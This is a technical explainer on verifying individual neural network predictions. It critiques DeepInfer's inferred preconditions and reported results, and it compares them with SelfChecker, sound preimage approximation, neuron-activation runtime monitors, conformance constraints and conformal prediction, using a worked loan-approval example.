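In the 1970s, Edsger Dijkstra defined a program's weakest precondition as the most permissive condition on the starting state that guarantees a given postcondition at the end. If a program adds 1 to x and the postcondition is x ≤ 10, the weakest precondition is x ≤ 9. In a longer program, one works backwards from the last step, using each step's precondition as the postcondition of the step before it. DeepInfer applies this procedure to a neural network, treating each layer as a step.

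In the experiments, the postcondition is that the network's output is at least 0.95. To carry it back through a layer, DeepInfer has to undo the activation function and then the weights. A sigmoid, for example, gives 0.95 or more only if its input is at least ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The weights are harder to undo, because most layers have different numbers of inputs and outputs and so have no exact inverse. DeepInfer uses least squares, which looks for inputs that come as close as possible to a wanted output. If n is the threshold on a layer's output, the rules for the threshold on its input x are:

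```
γ = (WᵀW)⁻¹·Wᵀ

linear:    x ≥ γ·n − b
sigmoid:   x ≥ γ·ln(n / (1 − n)) − b
ReLU:      x ≥ γ·n − b   and   x ≥ −γ·b
```

At the first layer, this leaves one threshold for each input feature. DeepInfer then counts how many validation inputs violate each feature's condition, and averages the counts over all features to get a limit V. For new data it counts again. L is the number of features whose count is above V, and M is the number whose count is not:

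```
L = 0:         "correct"
L < V < M:     "correct"
M < V < L:     "incorrect"
L = V = M:     "uncertain"
```

Taken literally, this rule can't work for a single applicant. One applicant violates each condition at most once, while V is an average count over the validation set, so whenever V is 1 or more, L is zero and the verdict is "correct". The rule also compares numbers of features with a number of violations, and it gives no verdict for combinations such as L = 3, M = 5 and V = 2. DeepInfer did reject individual inputs in the experiments, so the program must scale the counts in a way the published algorithm leaves out.

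### Why the conditions are not sound

The loan network shows what least squares does to a precondition. Take m ≥ 0.2 as the postcondition, and write r1 and r2 for ReLU(h1) and ReLU(h2), so that m = r1 − r2. This last step has two inputs and one output, so WᵀW has no inverse, and the same is true of the last layer in Ahmed and colleagues' own example. The usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, gives:

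```
last step:     r1 ≥ 0.1        r2 ≥ −0.1
first layer:   income ≥ 0.001  savings ≥ 0.099  s ≥ 0
```

An applicant with income 0.6, savings 0.1 and s = 1 meets all three conditions on the inputs. But h1 and h2 are both 0.7, so the margin is 0 and the network refuses. A true weakest precondition would exclude this applicant.

The error starts in the last step. A high r2 lowers the margin, so r2 needs an upper limit, which depends on r1. Least squares instead divides the target of 0.2 equally between the two neurons and sets a minimum for each. The rules also subtract the bias after applying γ, but undoing Wx + b requires subtracting it first. In a layer with 8 inputs and 12 outputs, subtracting it afterward would mean subtracting a list of 12 numbers from a list of 8.

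Pseudo-inverses have a legitimate use in program analysis if the user gives up the worst-case guarantee. Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) use them in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* to follow a probability distribution through a network, and describe the result as an average case that is "not safe". In one example, two inputs, x1 and x2, are spread evenly between −3 and 3, and both neurons of the first layer compute ReLU(x1 + x2). The analysis finds that the neurons are either both zero or both positive, each with probability 1/2. Such results depend on the assumed input distribution.

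Even an exact precondition would not help the bank much. The exact precondition of "the output is at least 0.95" is the set of all inputs that satisfy this condition, so the bank can check whether an applicant belongs to it by running the network. DeepInfer's later steps don't use correct answers either, since it counts violations on the validation data without looking at the labels. Any link between violations and mistakes therefore has to be shown by experiment.

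### DeepInfer's results

Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 networks from Kaggle and earlier research, each with 3 to 7 layers. The networks make yes-or-no predictions on four tabular datasets (Pima Diabetes, House Price, Bank Customer and German Credit). The datasets have 8 to 28 features and 153 to 2,116 unseen inputs each. In the evaluation, the researchers counted "uncertain" as "incorrect".

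DeepInfer's main scores are for the networks with higher accuracy. Its recall, the share of right predictions that it accepts, was 0.98. Its precision, the share of accepted predictions that are right, was 0.76. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.84. Ahmed and colleagues report a recall of 0.59 and an F1 score of 0.52 for SelfChecker, an earlier method.

A rule that always answers "correct" does well on these measures. It accepts every right prediction, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the network's accuracy. The table compares it with DeepInfer on some of the networks, using the counts that Ahmed and colleagues give:

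| Network | Wrong predictions | Errors caught | Right predictions rejected | F1, DeepInfer | F1, always "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes PD1 | 34 of 153 | 1 | 1 | 0.874 | 0.875 |
| House Price HP1 | 145 of 292 | 18 | 2 | 0.692 | 0.670 |
| Bank BM1 | 1,044 of 2,116 | 60 | 85 | 0.649 | 0.673 |
| Bank BM3 | 1,024 of 2,116 | 550 | 533 | 0.526 | 0.681 |
| German Credit GC7 | 2 of 200 | 0 | 5 | 0.982 | 0.995 |
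| German Credit GC8 | 2 of 200 | 1 | 56 | 0.833 | 0.995 |
| German Credit GC9 | 2 of 200 | 1 | 56 | 0.833 | 0.995 |

DeepInfer clearly beats the constant rule on only two of the 29 networks, HP1 and HP2. It scores lower on 19, and the scores are equal to two decimal places on the other eight. DeepInfer accepted every prediction on seven of those eight.

For GC8 and GC9, DeepInfer rejected 56 correct predictions for each error it caught. For GC7, it rejected five correct predictions and caught no errors. Over all nine German Credit networks, it rejected 392 of 1,782 correct predictions (22.0%) and 4 of 18 wrong ones (22.2%). Rejecting 22% of the predictions at random would do as well on average. These networks are also an unusual test because all nine have an accuracy of exactly 99%, while the networks in the fairness experiments reached about 75% on German Credit.

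The bank networks made far more errors. Their stated accuracies are between 79% and 84%, but they were right on only about half of the unseen inputs. On ten of the twelve networks, DeepInfer accepted wrong predictions slightly more often than right ones.

Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between the number of violations and the number of wrong predictions. They compare whole networks, and a dataset with 2,116 inputs and 28 features naturally produces more of both than one with 153 inputs and 8 features. The link disappears within a single dataset. Among the bank networks, the one with the most violations (27,241) made 1,024 wrong predictions, and the one with the fewest (7,370) made 1,062. All nine German Credit networks made two wrong predictions, though their violations ranged from 959 to 2,401.

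The counts of accepted predictions are uncertain because two of the paper's tables disagree for 18 of the 29 networks, though they agree for all nine German Credit networks. For the diabetes network PD4, DeepInfer rejects 116 of 153 predictions in one table and none in the other.

### The comparison with SelfChecker

SelfChecker, by Yan Xiao and colleagues, checks a prediction using the values in the network's internal layers. For each class, it estimates how common the new input's values in a layer were among training inputs of that class. It uses kernel density estimation, which spreads a small bump of probability around each training example and adds up the bumps. If the estimates from selected layers favor a different class from the network's final answer, SelfChecker raises an alarm.

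It was poorly suited to the 29 networks. Its developers told Ahmed and colleagues that they had evaluated it on image networks with more than eight layers and a softmax output. It stopped with an error on five of the bank networks and raised no alarms on many others.

The scores also seem to measure different things. DeepInfer's results count a right prediction as a positive, but SelfChecker's results for GC5 to GC9 must count a mistake as one. Each of these networks made 2 mistakes and 198 right predictions, and the results list 2 false negatives and 198 true negatives. SelfChecker missed both mistakes on each network, so its recall is 0, but it would be 1 by DeepInfer's definition. On GC4, SelfChecker found both mistakes without a false alarm, while DeepInfer accepted all 200 predictions. Some of SelfChecker's other rows fit neither definition, so the gap between 0.98 and 0.59 is poor evidence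 that DeepInfer is better.

DeepInfer was faster. It took an average of 0.7 to 3.5 seconds for a test set, depending on the dataset, compared with 3.6 to 5.7 seconds for SelfChecker. (The overhead of "0.22 sec" in Ahmed and colleagues' summary appears to be the ratio of running time to training time.)

### Sound backward analysis

Kwiatkowska and Zhang distinguish forward analysis, which starts from a set of inputs, from backward analysis, which starts from a set of outputs and looks for the inputs that lead there, called the preimage. Computing the preimage exactly means examining every region where the network is linear, and large networks have too many. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead computes two sound approximations, an inner set that lies entirely inside the preimage and an outer set that contains it.

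Both come from the linear bounds that verifiers already use. Suppose that, for every input x in the region under analysis, the network's margin m lies between A·x + b and A'·x + b'. Then:

```
inner set:   A·x + b > 0      implies   m > 0
outer set:   m > 0            implies   A'·x + b' > 0
```

For loan applicants with s = 1 and any income and savings between 0 and 1, h2 lies between −0.8 and 1.2. The linear bounds on the margin are then:

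```
0.4·x1 + 1.6·x2 − 0.6   ≤   m   ≤   2·x2 − 0.2
```

The inner set contains everyone for whom the left side is positive, and the network is guaranteed to approve them. This set covers 75% of the unit square. The outer set contains everyone with savings above 0.1, and the network is guaranteed to refuse everyone else. An applicant with income 0.3 and savings 0.2 is in the outer set but not the inner one. Splitting on the sign of h2 makes the bounds exact, and the inner set grows to 90% of the square, which covers every applicant the network approves.

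PREMAP repeats such splits on inputs or neurons. It uses random samples to estimate which piece has the largest gap between the approximation and the preimage, and splits that piece next. The samples only guide the search, so every intermediate result is sound and the user can stop at any time. The final description is a list of non-overlapping polytopes.

Preimages can also be used to check whether a network gives the required output on a large enough proportion of a region. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a small network assigns points on a square to four parking lots, and the property requires it to choose the first lot for at least 90% of that lot's area. An ordinary verifier could only report that the network fails somewhere in that area.

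*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to convolutional networks. Its tool, PREMAP2, chooses splits by how loose the bounds on each neuron are and draws new samples when a piece has too few. The paper applies it to stickers on traffic signs, modelled as patches of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels that can take any colour. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, PREMAP2 completed three times as many of the non-trivial patch problems as PREMAP. Users can also weight the inputs by how likely they are. This addresses the difficulty with shares of volume that arose for fairness, although the resulting proportions are estimates with confidence intervals.

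A sound preimage gives the bank the same information about a new customer as running the network once. It is useful for describing the network's decision across a whole population. A loan officer can read the inequalities and notice, for instance, that the network approves applicants whom the bank's policy excludes. Björklund and colleagues also use inner and outer sets to certify outliers, but this requires an output that marks an input as unusual.

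### Monitors built from training data

A runtime monitor checks a deployed network's neurons and issues a warning when they behave in an unfamiliar way. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records which ReLUs in a layer near the output are on. For each class, it stores the patterns of all training inputs that the network classified correctly. After deployment, it issues a warning if a new input's pattern differs from every stored pattern of the predicted class in more than γ neurons.

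They tested the monitor on a network for handwritten digits with an error rate of 1.19%, watching a layer of 40 neurons. The last two columns follow from that error rate and the first two results:

| γ | Inputs with a warning | Warnings that were real errors | Errors caught | Right predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

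At γ = 2, a prediction with a warning is about 27 times as likely to be wrong as an average one, but the monitor misses five out of six errors. On stop signs, raising γ from 0 to 3 reduced the warnings from 32.92% to 4.58% of images and raised the share of warnings that flagged real errors from 10.13% to 54.54%. These percentages fit a set of just 240 images, in which case the 54.54% would be six errors among 11 warnings.

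Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, store the neurons' values instead of on-off patterns. For each class, they collect the values that correctly classified training inputs produce in the watched layers, group similar ones into clusters and draw the tightest box around each cluster. The monitor accepts a prediction if a new input's values lie in one of the predicted class's boxes, and it can require this match in several layers.

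Suppose the bank's earlier successful loans gave r1 between 0.5 and 1.3 and r2 between 0 and 0.7, and the bank watches these two neurons:

```
income 5,   savings 3,   s = 0:   r1 = 8.0   r2 = 2.0   outside: warning
income 6,   savings 0.5, s = 1:   r1 = 6.5   r2 = 5.7   outside: warning
income 0.1, savings 0.9, s = 0:   r1 = 1.0   r2 = 0     inside: accepted
```

The first two are the distant applicant and the typing error from the previous section, whose large safe radii did not reveal a problem. An on-off monitor would accept both because they turn on all the neurons, as an ordinary applicant does. The third applicant has an unusual combination of low income and high savings, but the ReLU turns h2 = −0.8 into zero, which is not unusual.

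Henzinger and colleagues trained image classifiers on some of a dataset's classes and then tested them on all the classes. They report detection and false-alarm rates only in charts. Monitoring more layers mainly added correct warnings. In one test on digits with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% would have removed all false alarms but missed more of the unknown digits. Octagons, which are more precise shapes, did worse in one layer than boxes did in four, and took 121 seconds instead of 2 for 10,000 images. The box monitor needed less than a millisecond per input in all the tests.

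A box monitor never rejects an input that its developers used to build it. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that it raises no false alarms once its boxes have "converged", meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them. Nobody can confirm convergence for future inputs. The researchers simulated it by adding the test images to the boxes, which necessarily removed every false alarm on those images.

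Small changes to a familiar input can push a neuron's value just outside its box. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) prevents this with the bounds that verifiers use. Before building the monitor, the method encloses all the values that small changes to each training input can produce. The earlier applicant at (0.6, 0.3) would contribute the ranges [0.8, 1.0] and [0.2, 0.4] for an ε of 0.05, and no change of that size could cause a warning. Boxes are still in use, for example in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026).

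A prediction can be wrong even when the input is familiar. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) distinguishes monitors that look for inputs outside the training distribution from monitors that look for mistakes, and points out that networks misclassify some of their own training data. If an applicant with income 0.6 and savings 0.3 is approved but later loses a job and defaults, the approval was wrong even though every neuron had a familiar value.

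### Constraints from the data alone

Conformance constraints, which Anna Fariha and colleagues introduced in 2021, are relationships between inputs that held throughout the training data, such as a weighted sum that stayed within a narrow range. They don't depend on the network. Ahmed and colleagues refer to the full set of constraints as a "safety envelope".

Suppose the savings of the bank's earlier applicants were always within 0.1 of half their income, so that x2 − 0.5·x1 lay between −0.1 and 0.1. For the applicant with income 0.1 and savings 0.9, the value is 0.85, which triggers a warning, although the box monitor accepted them. The distant applicant and the typing error, with values of 0.5 and −2.5, also break the constraint.

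Ahmed and colleagues object that two different networks trained on the same data get the same conformance constraints. The constraints would therefore accept and reject the same applicants for the loan network as for the network in the previous section that reverses its decisions. When the constraints reject an applicant, the bank still learns that it has no experience with such applicants, which is a good reason to send the case to a loan officer.

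### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to measure how wrong the network tends to be. Its output is a set of possible answers for each input, and the set has a guaranteed probability of containing the correct one. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training, called the calibration data.
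2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to its correct label.
3. Choose an error rate α and take a threshold q, the score with rank (n + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are in ascending order.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score is at most q.

Suppose the bank has 99 past loans and chooses α = 0.1. The threshold is then the 90th smallest score, say 0.60. For the applicant at (0.6, 0.3) with s = 0, the network's margin of 0.6 gives "will repay" a probability of 65%. The scores are 0.35 for "will repay" and 0.65 for "will not repay", so the set contains only "will repay". An applicant with the same income but savings of 0.1 gets a probability of 55%. Both scores, 0.45 and 0.55, are below the threshold, so the set contains both labels and the bank can't use it to decide this case.

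The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires no assumption about the network or the data's distribution, but the new input and the calibration data must be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one fixed population meet this condition. If a recession changes who applies for loans or who repays them, new applicants are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, and the guarantee no longer holds.

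The probability is also an average over all inputs. At α = 0.1, the sets could be wrong for every member of a group that makes up a tenth of the applicants. The 90% also does not apply separately to sets with one label. If 50 of 100 applicants get both labels, those sets are always right, so all ten permitted errors could fall on the other 50, and only 80% of the one-label sets would be correct.

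Conformal prediction doesn't detect unfamiliar inputs either. The distant applicant at (5, 3) has an approval probability of 99.8%, so the prediction set contains only "will repay", just as it does for the familiar applicant. The guarantee doesn't cover the distant applicant, because the calibration data included nobody similar, but the method doesn't flag this.

### Combining statistics, monitors and verification

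Small deliberate changes to the input also break exchangeability. Jeary and colleagues restore the guarantee by using a verifier to compute the lowest score each label could have within a distance ε of a new input. They include a label in the prediction set if its lowest score is at most q. The set then contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α even if somebody has altered the input by up to ε.

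Tighter bounds give more useful sets. For the applicant at (0.6, 0.3) and ε = 0.05, interval bounds guarantee a margin of at least 0.4, so the score for "will not repay" is at least 0.599. This is under the threshold of 0.60, so the set must contain both labels. Linear bounds give the exact minimum margin of 0.5, which raises the lowest possible score for "will not repay" to 0.622. This is above the threshold, so the set contains only "will repay".

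A second version runs the verifier on the calibration data and raises q instead, so it needs no verification after deployment. Earlier robust methods relied on randomised smoothing and covered only changes measured by straight-line distance. Jeary and colleagues' method works with any distance that the verifier supports. On three image datasets, its prediction sets were smaller on average and still reached the guaranteed coverage.

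*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) also offers an alternative to enlarging the sets, which is to keep the ordinary ones and prove how far an attack can lower their coverage, for all values of ε at once. This is efficient for networks with a known limit on how fast their scores can change, like those that abstain near a decision boundary.

Other recent work studies neural networks that control machines, where a mistake may only matter several steps later. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) draws a safe box around the planned state at each time step and uses conformal prediction to check, at a chosen confidence level, that the controlled system stays inside. The test runs are independent and therefore exchangeable, but the result covers only disturbances that arise in the same way as in those runs.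 *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal bounds for the part of a system that interprets camera images, because that part is hard to model exactly, and verifies the rest symbolically.

A monitor can also run a verifier while the system operates. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes such a monitor for a "certificate", a second neural network whose values are supposed to show that a controller stays safe. Verifying the certificate for every possible state takes too much computation, so the monitor finds a set containing every state the system could reach in the next few steps and verifies the certificate only there. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, it detected violations with little extra computation. A lender has no comparable safety condition to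 check before the loan is due.

*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) recommends runtime monitoring as a complement to worst-case and probabilistic guarantees, and warns that probabilistic ones can miss rare events. The table compares the methods for single predictions:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | nothing | violations of the inferred conditions accompany errors | 0.7 to 3.5 seconds per test set |
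| SelfChecker | nothing | layer values separate right from wrong predictions | 3.6 to 5.7 seconds per test set |
| Sound preimage | inputs in the inner set get the stated output, and inputs outside the outer set don't | a correct tool and exact arithmetic | up to 10 minutes per problem in PREMAP2's tests, then a few sums per input |
| On-off monitor | a warning means that no correctly classified training input of that class had a similar pattern | unfamiliar patterns accompany errors | about 2 milliseconds per input, for layers of up to about 200 neurons |
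| Box monitor | a warning means that the neuron values lie outside the boxes of the predicted class | the training data covers normal variation | under 1 millisecond per input |
| Conformance constraints | a warning means that the input breaks a relationship found in the training data | that relationship matters for the prediction | a few sums per input, without access to the network |
| Conformal prediction | the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α, on average | new and calibration data are exchangeable | labelled calibration data, then one comparison per label |
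| Conformal prediction with a verifier | the same, even after any change of up to ε | the data were exchangeable before the change, and the bounds are sound | one verifier run per new input or per calibration example |
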